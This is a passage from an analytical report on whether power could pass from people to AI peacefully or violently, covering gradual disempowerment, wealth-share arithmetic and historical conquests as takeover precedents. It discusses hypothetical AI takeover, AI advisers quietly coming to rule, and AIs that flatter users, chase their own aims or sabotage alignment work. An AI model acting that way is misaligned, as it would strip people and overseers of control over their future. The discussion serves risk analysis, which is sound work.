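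Even if trade, property and law keep the peace, people could still lose power, because AIs could buy nearly everything that gives people influence without breaking a contract. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* doesn't count it as a takeover if AIs acquire their power by paying people for it and largely keep their side of the deals.

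## How power could pass to machines without a war

AIs could end up with most of what gives people influence without breaking a single contract. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) goes further, arguing that people could lose control of their civilisation even if no AI tried to take it. Companies, governments and individuals would hand over work and decisions to machines because they were better or cheaper, and each handover would make the next one harder to refuse.

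### What keeps institutions on people's side

Economies, cultures and states serve people at least roughly, partly because people steer them openly by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these institutions can't work without people, a dependence that is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it. Shops need customers with wages and armies need soldiers, so a society that neglects its people badly enough eventually fails.

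In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Most production therefore depends on people, both as workers and as customers. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, workers moved to others, but AI could take over those too. A firm that required human approval for its decisions would be slower than its rivals. Young people would stop training for jobs they expected to vanish, which would give firms even more reason to automate. As wages fell, consumers would account for a smaller share of spending, and firms would have less reason to make what people want.

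Culture has depended on people in a similar way. An ideology that ruins its believers tends to die out with them, which limits how harmful a successful ideology can be. If AIs could also create and spread ideas, an ideology could flourish while its human followers did badly. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

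The state is the clearest case. Imagine a country that produces 100 units a year, 60 of them through people's work, and taxes everything at 30%. A crackdown that kept a fifth of its people from working would reduce output by 12 units and tax revenue by 3.6, or 12% of the budget. Now suppose AI raises output to 1,000 while people's work contributes only 10. The same crackdown would reduce revenue by 0.6, or 0.2% of the budget. A government that cared only about revenue would have had a strong reason to keep its people educated, healthy and free to move around before AI, but almost none afterwards.

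Such a government would also no longer need people to enforce its decisions. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can decline to apply a cruel rule. AI could replace them all, and better surveillance could help the government stop protests before they grew. Elections might continue, but the government could ignore the results with less risk.

Replacing all the wages people used to earn would take 60 units, a fifth of the new budget. If output grew tenfold again, that share would fall to 2%. A government could easily afford either to repress people or to support them, and we can't tell from these figures which it would choose.

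Kulveit and colleagues cite countries that live on oil, which political scientists call *rentier states*, as evidence that governments listen less to citizens whose taxes they don't need. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) exaggerates when it says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The Saudi and Omani governments have spent much of their oil money on public jobs and services while allowing their citizens little political power. Norway is a healthy democracy, but it was a democracy before it found oil. These cases suggest that people can lose political power without losing their income, and that institutions built beforehand can protect both. They can't show what happens when a state no longer needs human soldiers, because every oil state still needs them.

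Trouble in one area can also make another harder to protect. If people lose their wages, the obvious remedy is for the state to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the state for their living just when it no longer needed them. The AI companies could also spend part of their profits on lobbying and persuasion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People who see their jobs and influence disappearing may organise, elect different governments or sabotage machines, and may start before the technology arrives because they expect it. He is right that these reactions make a smooth transfer of power less likely, but they don't guarantee that people keep control, and some would be violent.

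### Two forecasts of a comfortable retirement

Writers have predicted for decades that machines would peacefully succeed humans, and some have welcomed the prospect. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994) that robots would reach human-level reasoning between 2030 and 2040. He based this mainly on the thousandfold improvement in machine calculation every twenty years. Robot companies would take over nearly all production, he predicted, and voters would tax them to pay everyone a pension. He suggested that the US government could do this by gradually lowering the retirement age "towards birth". He called the result the long, comfortable retirement of the original human race.

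Moravec thought the machines would go along with this because only people would have the vote and because engineers would build the law into each company's controlling software, including human rights, limits on collusion and a duty to suppress outlaws. Keeping a human enslaved takes force and constant vigilance, he argued, but a robot "can be constructed to enjoy the role." His machines would be happy to die rather than break the law. He was assuming a solution to what safety researchers now call the alignment problem. He expected engineers to write the desired character into a machine and adjust it until it worked, whereas developers today train systems whose goals they can't reliably read.

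In his longer forecast, superintelligence would be too dangerous for Earth, so it would grow in space, where companies that had lost their human customers would redesign themselves and gradually abandon their built-in laws. Moravec expected this frontier to develop faster than Earth's "tame economy", and suggested that law-abiding companies might have to defend the planet. But the defenders would then be growing more slowly than the companies they were defending it against, and such shifts in power make old bargains hard to keep. Moravec wasn't troubled that machines would eventually replace us. In a 1995 interview archived by Elon University, he said the robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents.

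The economist Robin Hanson relied on property and law instead. His book *The Age of Em* describes an economy run by *ems*, computer emulations of particular human brains. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he explains that all humans would soon have to retire, but collectively they would be rich and getting richer fast. Ems would multiply until their wages barely covered the cost of running them. They would crowd into a few dense cities and leave the rest of Earth to humans, "at least for a while." The economist Bryan Caplan explains on Econlib that humans would fare better because they would own land, capital and huge numbers of robots, while most ems would have only their labour to sell.

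Hanson drew on history and law to explain why he expected humans to survive in this way. In an interview for Fox Business' *Rule Breaker Investing*, he agreed that humans would become a marginal group, as foragers did after farming began and farmers did after the Industrial Revolution. Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes his comparison of living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to, where you need the inhabitants to respect your property but not to share your values. He thought people could prosper for a long time if the robots used the same body of law with us as among themselves.

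Hanson's ems typically think a thousand times faster than people, so ten calendar years would give an em ten thousand years of experience, far longer than any human legal system has lasted. Caplan, in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, expects people to remain in charge of politics and business as long as the machines have the psychology of robots. That is little reassurance in Hanson's scenario, because ems are copies of people and would presumably have people's ambitions.

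### How bad a small share would be

Barnett would call Hanson's world a success, while others would call it disempowerment. In the discussion that Leong started, Barnett complained that "disempowerment" covers both a prosperous world and an oppressive one. Dung answered that the ambiguity affects only one premise of his own argument, that misaligned AIs will try to disempower humanity. Anyone who expects AIs to compromise should find the prosperous world much more likely than the oppressive one.

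Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disempowerment. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than today but control less and less of what happens. The paper compares this with Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways produce more art and reach more people than ever but remain marginal in the countries around them. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs. The paper treats even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer choose its own future.

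A commenter under Millidge (2025), *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, argued that peaceful disempowerment needn't be bad if AIs deserve a share of the future, as our children do. Another asked whether, on that reasoning, he could have all the first commenter's possessions. Their disagreement is about values, so no forecast can settle it. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, by the philosopher Bales, distinguishes "power over" from "power to". People could lose all power over the machines and still have the power to live much as they liked.

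The first condition could also turn into the second. Suppose people receive 1% of world income, rent on land makes up 5% of it, and people need a third of the land to feed themselves, about as much as they farm now. Renting that land would take 1.7% of world income, which is more than they have, so they could go hungry even with plenty of films, medicines and machines. Economic growth wouldn't help, because the rent would grow with the economy. People would have to own the land already, or learn to feed themselves from less than a fifth of it.

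David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, described such a sequence in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours Podcast. He expects a long period in which people enjoy luxury apartments while the machine economy keeps doubling. Eventually land or energy becomes scarce. A family on one acre may then look "criminally decadent" to a society that could run millions of virtual minds on the same resources. Duvenaud admitted that he has no "slam-dunk story" in which humans fail to keep some small rent forever. He still put the chance of doom by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%. These claims are hard to reconcile unless most of that probability comes from people losing control of the future rather than starving.

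### Whether competition forces the handover

The paper describes a substantial risk, but others make stronger claims. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, calls gradual disempowerment the baseline scenario even if developers solve alignment, and thinks people are unlikely to survive it for long. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who estimated a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control in a way that ends in extinction through pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict. These claims require competition strong enough to defeat nearly every attempt to stop the process.

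The competitive pressure to remove human control depends on how much that control slows a firm's growth. If checks by people make a firm grow 2% a year more slowly than its rivals, its size relative to them will halve in 35 years. If the gap is 20%, it will halve in less than four. A law that imposed the same checks on every firm would remove the disadvantage at home, but no government could impose it on foreign firms. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard such rules as stopgaps. The more value a rule sacrifices, the harder people will try to get around it, and if only some countries adopt it, the countries whose citizens have the least power may end up with the strongest economies.

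Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that this would disempower everyone. If AIs reliably do what their owners want, income from capital goes to the owners, who are people. An owner can stay competitive by letting an AI run the business unsupervised, while still keeping the profits. Even if AIs earned wages, governments could tax them at more than 50%. Davidson also points out that a few dozen people run the leading companies and the governments of the United States and China. If truthful AI advisers warned them that they were about to lose everything, they should be able to strike a deal. He guesses that a future in which alignment is solved but all humans still lose power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

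This argument is strong for presidents and chief executives, but it is little reassurance to the rest of humanity. Davidson grants that most people could lose their influence without any small group trying to seize it. In this report's terms, power would pass to people who depend on AI rather than to AI itself, but nearly everyone would be disempowered in either case.

The argument also depends on AIs being loyal to the right people. A ministry's AI could serve the ministry faithfully while the ministry stopped serving voters, and Kulveit and colleagues stress that society can drift even while each system follows its instructions exactly. Giving every citizen a capable AI representative might help, but Duvenaud doubts that governments would allow it, since an AI able to organise effective protests could also organise a coup.

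Davidson then tries to make the best case against his own view. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies in several competing blocs, and hundreds of firms adapting their models for customers. The AIs don't seek power, but they flatter people and spend some resources on worthless aims of their own. Customers prefer the flattery, come to believe that the distant future doesn't matter, and treat anyone who warns them as an enemy. People who refuse to use such AIs grow poorer and lose influence. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected. Its weak point is that the AIs must stay slightly misaligned for years while millions of them work on alignment. He thinks they would more likely either fix the problem or sabotage the work, and sabotage would bring back the familiar danger of AIs that seek power. Barnett relies on a similar hope when he suggests, in the discussion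 under Leong's post, that each generation of aligned AI could help people align the next.

Voters have more power early in the transition than they will later. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes organising AI agents into legally accountable corporations, answers fears of gradual disempowerment by arguing that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. That is true at first, which is a reason to act early. *Token Taxes* recommends taxing AI use before governments lose their incentive to care for citizens. But the right to vote protects people only while somebody carries out the result, and the danger is that the officials and soldiers who would insist on it will have been replaced.

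Even a complete loss of influence might be temporary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have no realistic way to restore their influence, and notes that people often delegate decisions while keeping the means to change the rules. If they had a 5% chance of regaining control in each decade, they would have about a 40% chance of doing so within a century. If that chance instead halved every decade, their total chance of ever regaining control would be no more than about 10%. Sahoo (2026), whose argument *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* summarises, gives a reason to expect the chance to decline. People delegate because machines are more efficient, then lose the skills they have stopped using, and finally can't resist. A society can still decide whether that happens to everyone, including people whose job is to maintain those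 skills.

### Living on property without bargaining power

Owners could become relatively poorer even if nobody stole from them. Millidge argues that a technological revolution changes which assets are valuable, as the Industrial Revolution did at the expense of landed aristocrats. Buying a share of everything wouldn't fully protect owners, because much of the growth comes from new firms that outsiders can't easily invest in. Some of the gains also go to whoever understands the new economy best, which would be the AIs.

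Small differences in returns could eventually leave people with a small share of wealth. Suppose people own 99% of all wealth and earn 3% a year on it, while AIs own 1% and earn 8%, and everyone reinvests everything. AIs would own half after about 97 years and 99% after about 194. By then people's wealth would have grown roughly 300-fold. The example assumes that AIs can own wealth, and Davidson sees no competitive reason to let them. It also assumes that AIs keep earning higher returns than people do, although people could hire AIs to invest for them. A commenter on Millidge's essay thought that with strongly aligned AI, people would probably keep most of the capital.

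Treating "people" as one group also hides differences in wealth. Mechanize's *Life after work* predicts that even a small amount of capital should pay for a comfortable retirement after full automation. Mechanize has an interest in this prediction because it sells tools for automating work, but it admits that those with almost no capital might starve without help. The gap could widen among owners too, according to Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, because large fortunes tend to earn higher returns by paying for better managers and reaching better investments. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds it highly plausible that workers would grow poor relative to those who own capital and AI.

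Living off property would also become riskier. People who lose their savings today can go back to work, but if their labour were worthless, a single confiscation, fraud or change in tax law could ruin them for good. If most people lived on a fixed public income, one group's gain would be another's loss. Duvenaud compares people in this position to baby birds cheeping for the same food. He adds that people without jobs would have time to protest every day, and that governments might try to keep order by restricting their freedom.

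A government that crushed mass protests by killing people on a large scale would make the transition violent. Critch's scenario wouldn't be peaceful either, since everyone dies in it. Neither scenario requires an AI to rebel, so ruling out rebellion doesn't establish that the transition will be peaceful.

A peaceful transition could still go badly for people. Someone who is 95% sure the transition will be peaceful, and thinks people have an even chance of doing well if it is, should put the chance of a peaceful and good outcome at 47.5%. Evidence that machines prefer trade to war would not raise that figure much, because it has hardly any bearing on how people would fare in a peaceful transition. A large increase would require evidence about who will own the machines, who will command them, and whether whoever holds power will still have to listen to everyone else.

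## Conquest and displacement as precedents for violence

People who expect a violent transition often point to history. Spaniards overthrew the two largest empires in the Americas within fifteen years of landing in Mexico, and the Neanderthals died out after modern humans reached Europe. They reason that superintelligence may do the same, since stronger newcomers have so often destroyed or ruled those already there.

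An argument from precedent works only if the new case shares the features that produced the old outcome. If penicillin cured one patient's pneumonia, it will probably help a second patient infected with the same bacterium, but not one infected with a virus, even if the symptoms are similar. In history, the features that mattered are hard to identify because each conquest happened only once, with many possible causes present together. The best way to identify them is to compare cases in which similar invaders met different conditions.

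Five features are worth checking in each case, because the arguments about bargaining, trade and law depend on them:

- The gap in power affects how much the stronger side risks by attacking.
- If the stronger side needs the weaker, it loses something by destroying it, though it may enslave people instead of trading with them.
- Shared institutions, such as courts that both sides use, give them a way to settle disputes and a reason to keep promises.
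- The speed of change limits how long the weaker side has to learn, copy and find help.
- Divisions within the weaker side let an invader recruit some of its members against the rest.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

The best-known argument of this kind is *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*. It describes three conquests from the early sixteenth century.

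Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlan, was an island city of more than 200,000. On the way there, Cortés fought some local peoples and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor, Moctezuma, let him into the city, and Cortés took him hostage and ruled through him. The expedition was illegal, so a Spanish force twice as large came to arrest Cortés. He defeated it in a surprise attack and added the survivors to his army. In the summer of 1520 the people of Tenochtitlan drove out the Spaniards, who suffered heavy losses, and smallpox then swept through the region. Cortés came back in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, and the city fell that August.

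Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men, after an epidemic and during a civil war. He promised the emperor, Atahualpa, that he came in peace, then ambushed his retinue and captured him. Pizarro gave orders through his prisoner for months, then killed Atahualpa, allied with some Inca generals and took the capital, Cuzco. The Spaniards' puppet ruler, Manco Inca, later escaped and led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake Cuzco. Inca resistance lasted until 1572.

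Afonso de Albuquerque sought to control ports rather than conquer empires. In 1506 he helped the Portuguese king plan to seize the strategic harbours of the Indian Ocean, which carried most of the world's trade, and shut other traders out. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo says that he had completed the plan by 1513, but this overstates his success. *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century* (De Jesus, 2021) dates the capture of Goa to 1510, Melaka to 1511 and Hormuz to 1515. In 1513 Albuquerque attacked Aden, which guarded the way into the Red Sea, and failed to take it.

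Kokotajlo infers from these cases that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world quickly. It can do so with a tiny share of the world's resources, with technology and cunning that are better "but not that much better", with little knowledge of the place, and while its members fight one another. He was answering people who thought an AI would need more power than everyone else combined before it could take over, a claim that one genuine counterexample is enough to refute.

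He doesn't infer that AI will take over, and he says that the cases prove nothing about AI. Going from "occasionally possible" to a forecast would also require showing that an AI would want to rule, that people would fail to stop it, and that such attempts usually succeed. He has only a little evidence for the last point. When he began writing, he had never heard of Albuquerque. He predicted from the other two cases that a third would exist, and found it the same morning. The prediction was correct, but he was looking for a success, and there were more failures than he acknowledges. For example, Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520, took about 300 men into the interior of Florida in 1528, and four of them survived.

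### How small the invading forces were

The army that took Tenochtitlan was large, and by Kokotajlo's own figures, Spaniards made up roughly 1% of it. According to Publishers Weekly's review, Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* presents the conquest as "in many respects a civil war between natives." This is no longer a daring opinion. Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (2004) complained that earlier historians had already debunked many of the myths Restall was attacking.

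*Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews eight histories of conquest, most of which stress Indigenous participation. One, by Stefan Rinke, presents the fall of Tenochtitlan as the end of a larger war among the peoples of the region, some of whom joined the Spaniards because they found them useful. Restall now regrets the phrase "native allies", because local leaders often proposed the alliances. *Indigenous Assistance in the Establishment of Portuguese Power in Asia* (1980) similarly attributes European success in Asia largely to exploiting local conflicts and winning local help. At Goa, Albuquerque employed mercenaries, war elephants and musicians.

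Historians also tend to lower the most astonishing numbers when they examine them. Portuguese chroniclers wrote that about a hundred of their countrymen defended Cochin against 80,000 men in 1504. De Jesus puts the attackers at 5,000 at most and the Portuguese at about 130, which reduces the odds from 800 to 1 to less than 40 to 1, and Cochin's small army fought beside the Portuguese. There is also a practical explanation for why Cortés destroyed his ships, which he supposedly did to stop his men from retreating. The historian John Schwaller explains in the University of Kansas' *‘Conquest of Mexico’ chronicles complex history of Spanish contact with New World* that the hulls had only months left before they needed rebuilding, and that the men saved the sails, ropes and metal before burning the timber.

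So 500 men did not overpower millions, but the precedent still isn't reassuring. The Spaniards started as useful outsiders in somebody else's war and ended up ruling both sides, in breach of treaties they had signed with their allies. Kokotajlo draws a parallel with AI by imagining a war between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers. That group wins, and the advisers turn out to be in charge. A government that gave an AI control of its army to beat a rival would take the same kind of risk as the peoples who helped Cortés.

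The comparison also depends on whether we count Cortés's party or Castile as the conqueror. Cortés claimed to speak for a distant king, and Kokotajlo grants that this may have been crucial in getting him a respectful hearing. *Indigenous Assistance* gives Castile about 7.5 million people and the Aztec empire about 27 million, a high estimate. On those figures, the Aztecs outnumbered Cortés's first party by 54,000 to 1 but Castile by less than 4 to 1. The smaller ratio is a better guide to how Spanish rule lasted, because ships kept bringing Spaniards after the city fell.

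### Weapons and disease

Kokotajlo says the Spaniards' technological advantage was real but not overwhelming. Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008), in *Arms and the Asian*, describe the fighting in Mexico and Peru as deeply unequal, because the defenders had never met handguns or steel weapons. They argue that even a slight military advantage was decisive against societies cut off from the technology of the rest of the world, but not against others. They write that Pizarro's 168 men and 67 horses could not have destroyed the Mughal Empire in India.

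Barnett objected that disease mattered more than weapons or cunning. Smallpox had probably killed the previous Inca emperor and much of his court, which set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. It also weakened Tenochtitlan before the last siege. Barnett added that many African societies were no better armed than the Aztecs and Incas, but Africans already had resistance to European diseases, and Europeans didn't conquer most of the continent until the late nineteenth century.

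In response, Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests may happen only in times of chaos. He later read several long histories and withdrew it. He points out that Cortés had captured the emperor and ruled through him for months before smallpox arrived, and that the epidemic killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies. Even if disease removed 90% of a society's strength, an invader outnumbered 10,000 to 1 would still be outnumbered 1,000 to 1, so a victory would still be surprising. Albuquerque won without help from plague. Imperial & Global Forum's *Conquerors* (2016), a review of a history of the Portuguese empire, makes the same observation about him.

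The reply about numbers assumes that a society's strength falls in proportion to its population. Barnett thinks a society that has lost nine-tenths of its people has more or less stopped functioning, since the dead include commanders, officials and farmers. But the first epidemics probably killed well under nine-tenths, and the Aztecs could still field a huge army in 1521. Kokotajlo has the stronger argument about whether Cortés could have won without smallpox. It is less clear whether Spain could have kept Mexico without disease, because later epidemics went on killing for decades and left fewer people who might have thrown the Spaniards out.

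Albuquerque's case is the strongest reply to Barnett, but it supports a narrower conclusion. Macmillan's *A Portuguese Empire of Commerce* says that the Portuguese took nearly all their main bases from small and weak states. *Myths of military revolution* explains early European expansion mainly by local support and by deference to strong non-Western powers. According to de Jesus, the Portuguese lost much of their advantage whenever they left their ships. In 1547 a Portuguese governor landed about 1,800 men near Broach to face some 5,000 troops under the sultan of Gujarat. When the sultan's army retreated to draw them inland, the governor ordered his men back to the river, and neither side attacked.

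Europeans took whole empires in the Americas but mostly ports in Asia. Barnett can attribute the difference to disease, and Subrahmanyam and Parker to the defenders' lack of access to foreign weapons. We can't tell from these three cases which explanation is right, because the Aztecs and Incas had both disadvantages and Albuquerque's opponents had neither. *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* argues that the usual explanations, disease and gunpowder, are both inadequate.

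Which explanation is right matters a lot for AI. If disease was decisive, the closest parallel is an AI that releases a pathogen that can't harm machines. If isolation was decisive, it matters whether people could understand and copy the machines' weapons. People who build and use AI are much less isolated than the Aztecs were, at least until a superintelligence invents things that nobody else can understand.

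### How long the conquests took

Kokotajlo writes of Cortés, "Two years later, he ruled the place." That is true of Tenochtitlan, but Restall's seven myths include the belief that the Spaniards completed their conquest. Dyck reports that the Kaqchikel Maya in Guatemala sided with the Spaniards, then rebelled against them twice, the second time from 1533 to 1535. In Peru, Incas captured horses and made Spanish prisoners manufacture gunpowder. The foreword to Huber and Schwaller's *Beyond Cortés and Montezuma* (2025) describes the conquest as extended and incomplete. Stephanie Wood, a contributor to the book, examined colonial texts in Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language, and found little evidence that their writers thought of themselves as conquered.

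Kokotajlo has a good answer to this. He says the moment that matters is when people lose their last realistic chance to drive the invaders out, even if the worst effects arrive a century later. Wood's finding makes that answer more worrying, since people may not notice when the chance has gone. But Kokotajlo's answer also means that the capture of an emperor doesn't necessarily end a people's chance to resist. Manco Inca had a real chance of retaking Cuzco several years after Atahualpa's death.

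Asian states had longer to adapt, and did so. When the Portuguese broke the siege of their fort at Diu in 1546, they captured thirty-six bronze guns from Gujarat's army. Two years later a Portuguese official complained to his king, in a letter de Jesus quotes, that "the entire world is full of firearms." By then the Portuguese had been in the Indian Ocean for fifty years, and a society facing superintelligence might have to catch up in a tiny fraction of that time.

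### Miller's catalogue of precedents

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, by the economist James Miller, lists thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong and pairs each with past events in which a similar pattern did serious harm. Miller aims to show that fears about AI extend familiar patterns and aren't fantasies.

Miller's category of takeover by a stronger party includes the same three conquests, along with cases that look less like an invasion. One is the British East India Company, which started as a trading firm and came to have its own army, taxes and laws across much of India. Miller compares it to AI systems that companies and governments adopt to manage trade or finance and that gradually come to govern. The Company fought wars to gain this power, so its rise wasn't peaceful, but many Indian rulers first dealt with it as a business partner or an ally.

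Another of the thirteen risks is that a force turns on the people it was recruited to serve. The sultans of Egypt bought boys from the steppe, cut them off from their families and trained them as elite cavalry, the Mamluks, who were supposed to be loyal to the ruler alone. When one sultan died during a war, Mamluk officers controlled the main army, the forts and the treasury, and they replaced the dynasty within a few years. This is a closer precedent for AI than Cortés's conquest, because the rulers selected and trained the soldiers themselves and then gave them the means to take over.

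The Ottoman sultans tried much the same thing with the Janissaries, who mutinied, blocked reforms and killed a sultan but never replaced the dynasty. Mahmud II destroyed the corps in 1826, after it had existed for more than four centuries. Miller reasonably presents both cases as warnings, but the same arrangement can end in a takeover or in a long and dangerous stalemate. Miller also includes the Polish soldiers whom Napoleon sent to Haiti to help put down a slave revolt. Some changed sides when they saw what they were fighting for. Their disobedience hurt Napoleon but helped the Haitians, so we can't predict from disloyalty alone how other people will fare.

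Some of Miller's cases involve no struggle for power. Traders in Bangladesh dusted turmeric with a poisonous lead pigment because buyers paid more for bright yellow turmeric. Miller uses this to illustrate systems that pursue a measure of success in ways that undermine the goal behind it. The example shows how people could come to harm without violence, but it provides little evidence about whether there would be a war.

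The catalogue is good evidence against the claim that nothing like this has ever happened. It can't show how likely such outcomes are, because Miller chose the cases because they went wrong. Miller also wrote the essay with extensive help from AI, which can find a dozen examples of almost any pattern in a few minutes. One could just as easily compile an equally long list of armies that obeyed their employers. Estimating a probability requires counting both kinds of case, as forecasters do when they take a frequency from a reference class (a set of past cases). *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects such reference classes.

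### The Neanderthals

Miller also argues that people dominate the Earth because their intelligence lets them outcompete stronger animals, and that superintelligence would outcompete people in the same way. The Neanderthals are the most popular example, since they were the animals most like us. They lived in Europe and western Asia for several hundred thousand years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, a few thousand years after modern humans spread through Europe. Many people conclude that modern humans were cleverer and killed them off.

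There is very little direct evidence that modern humans killed Neanderthals. A Neanderthal man from Shanidar Cave in Iraq had a rib wound that a light thrown spear could have made, and archaeologists associate such spears with modern humans. But another Neanderthal could have wounded him, or he could have had an accident. Archaeologists have found no site where modern humans clearly massacred Neanderthals. That doesn't rule out violence, because few skeletons survive from the period and a spear through the stomach may leave no mark on bone.

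Genetic evidence shows that Neanderthals and modern humans had children together. Most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa get between 1% and 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals, most of it from interbreeding about 50,000 to 43,000 years ago. A man who lived in what is now Romania about 40,000 years ago had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to six generations back. We can't determine from DNA whether these children came from friendly contact, the capture of women in raids, or both.

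DNA also shows that Neanderthals lived in small groups with little genetic variety. The parents of one Neanderthal woman from Siberia were as closely related as half-siblings. Populations that small can die out through inbreeding, a shortage of mates and bad luck, even without a competitor.

Neanderthals could have died out through competition with modern humans, without any fighting. Suppose the two groups started out equally numerous on land that could feed 10,000 people, and modern humans left 5% more surviving children per head in each generation. After 5,000 years, or about 200 generations, modern humans would outnumber Neanderthals by about 17,000 to 1, which leaves less than one Neanderthal in a population of 10,000. With a 2% advantage, there would be about one Neanderthal for every 50 modern humans. A slightly better diet or wider networks of friends to turn to in a bad year might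 have given modern humans such an advantage.

Nobody knows how much violence, competition, interbreeding and chance each contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance, so nobody knows which features a new case would have to share to end the same way. It isn't clear that modern humans were more intelligent. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours, made complex tools and controlled fire. Some of the first modern humans to reach Europe also died out, leaving no descendants that geneticists can detect today. If a difference in intelligence had decided the outcome, those early groups should have done better.

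The Neanderthals are poor evidence for a violent transition, but somewhat better evidence that a population can disappear because a competitor uses the same land slightly more effectively, even if the competitor intends no harm.

### Scoring the cases

The table compares the four cases on the five features. The last row describes superintelligence as pessimists expect it, with fast progress and no lasting need for people.

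| Case | Gap in power | Did the stronger side need the weaker? | Shared institutions | Speed | Divisions within the weaker side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés in Mexico | Large in weapons, but Spaniards were few | Yes, for allies and then labour | Almost none | Two years for the capital, decades for the region | Deep |
| Pizarro in Peru | Large in weapons, but Spaniards were few | Yes, for allies and then labour | Almost none | About a year to Cuzco, forty to end resistance | Deep, with a civil war |
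| Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean | Large at sea, small on land | Yes, for trade and local help | Some markets and treaties | Five years for three major ports | Many rival states |
| Modern humans and Neanderthals | Unknown, perhaps small | Not as far as we know | None known | Thousands of years | Small, scattered groups |
| Superintelligence | Could be larger than in any other row | At first, but perhaps not later | Many at the start | Perhaps a few years | Rival states and companies |

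The three conquests most resemble a possible AI takeover in the divisions among the people involved. Governments and companies distrust one another at least as much as the Aztecs' neighbours distrusted the Aztecs, and an AI could offer each of them help against the others. These cases are evidence that, if a takeover happens, people will help to bring it about.

The Spanish conquests give reason to doubt that an AI's dependence on people would keep the peace. In the University of Kansas article, Schwaller stresses that the colonial economy ran on native labour because there were never enough Spaniards to do the work. That gave the Spaniards a reason to keep native people alive, but they still used force to rule and exploit them. An AI that could build its own workers would lack even that reason, so in this respect the danger may be greater than the conquests suggest.

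Shared institutions are a reason to expect a transition to superhuman AI to be less violent than the conquest of Mexico. Cortés and Moctezuma had no common court, currency or law, and each had grown up without knowing that the other's world existed. AI systems learn from human writing and work inside human companies under human law. Albuquerque's opponents had more in common with him than Moctezuma had with Cortés, and they kept far more of their power, though they also had better weapons than the Aztecs. The Mamluks are a reason not to rely too much on shared institutions, because they lived and worked inside the state they took over.

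The five features also leave out motive. The Spaniards crossed the Atlantic to get rich, and their conduct in the Caribbean had already shown that they would use force to do it. A forecaster who uses them as a precedent for AI assumes that the machines will want something people have and be willing to take it, and must base that assumption on evidence about how AI systems behave.

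## Peaceful changes of power as precedents for peace

Stronger newcomers don't always attack. Around 1900, Britain let the United States replace it as the leading power in the Americas. Over the nineteenth century, Britain's landowners gave up control of Parliament without a revolution. Anyone who expects a peaceful transition can cite these cases, as pessimists cite Cortés. But in both cases the side in charge lost its position, so these are precedents for avoiding a war rather than for staying in control.

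### How Britain made way for the United States

The American economy overtook Britain's in the early 1870s. By 1916 it was larger than the whole British Empire's, according to the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, a Harvard University collection of historical rivalries. In 1895 the United States demanded that Britain accept arbitration in its dispute with Venezuela over the border of British Guiana. Investors on the New York Stock Exchange panicked at the prospect of war. In January 1896 the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, told his finance minister that a war with America in the near future was "something more than a possibility."

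Britain accepted arbitration. The arbitrators awarded it most of the disputed land, but it had conceded that the United States could interfere in quarrels between Europe and Latin America. In 1901 Britain gave up its treaty right to an equal say over any canal across Central America. In 1903 the British member of a tribunal sided with the Americans over Alaska's border, which infuriated Canadians. Britain also gave way on fishing rights, and it got nothing in return for any of these concessions.

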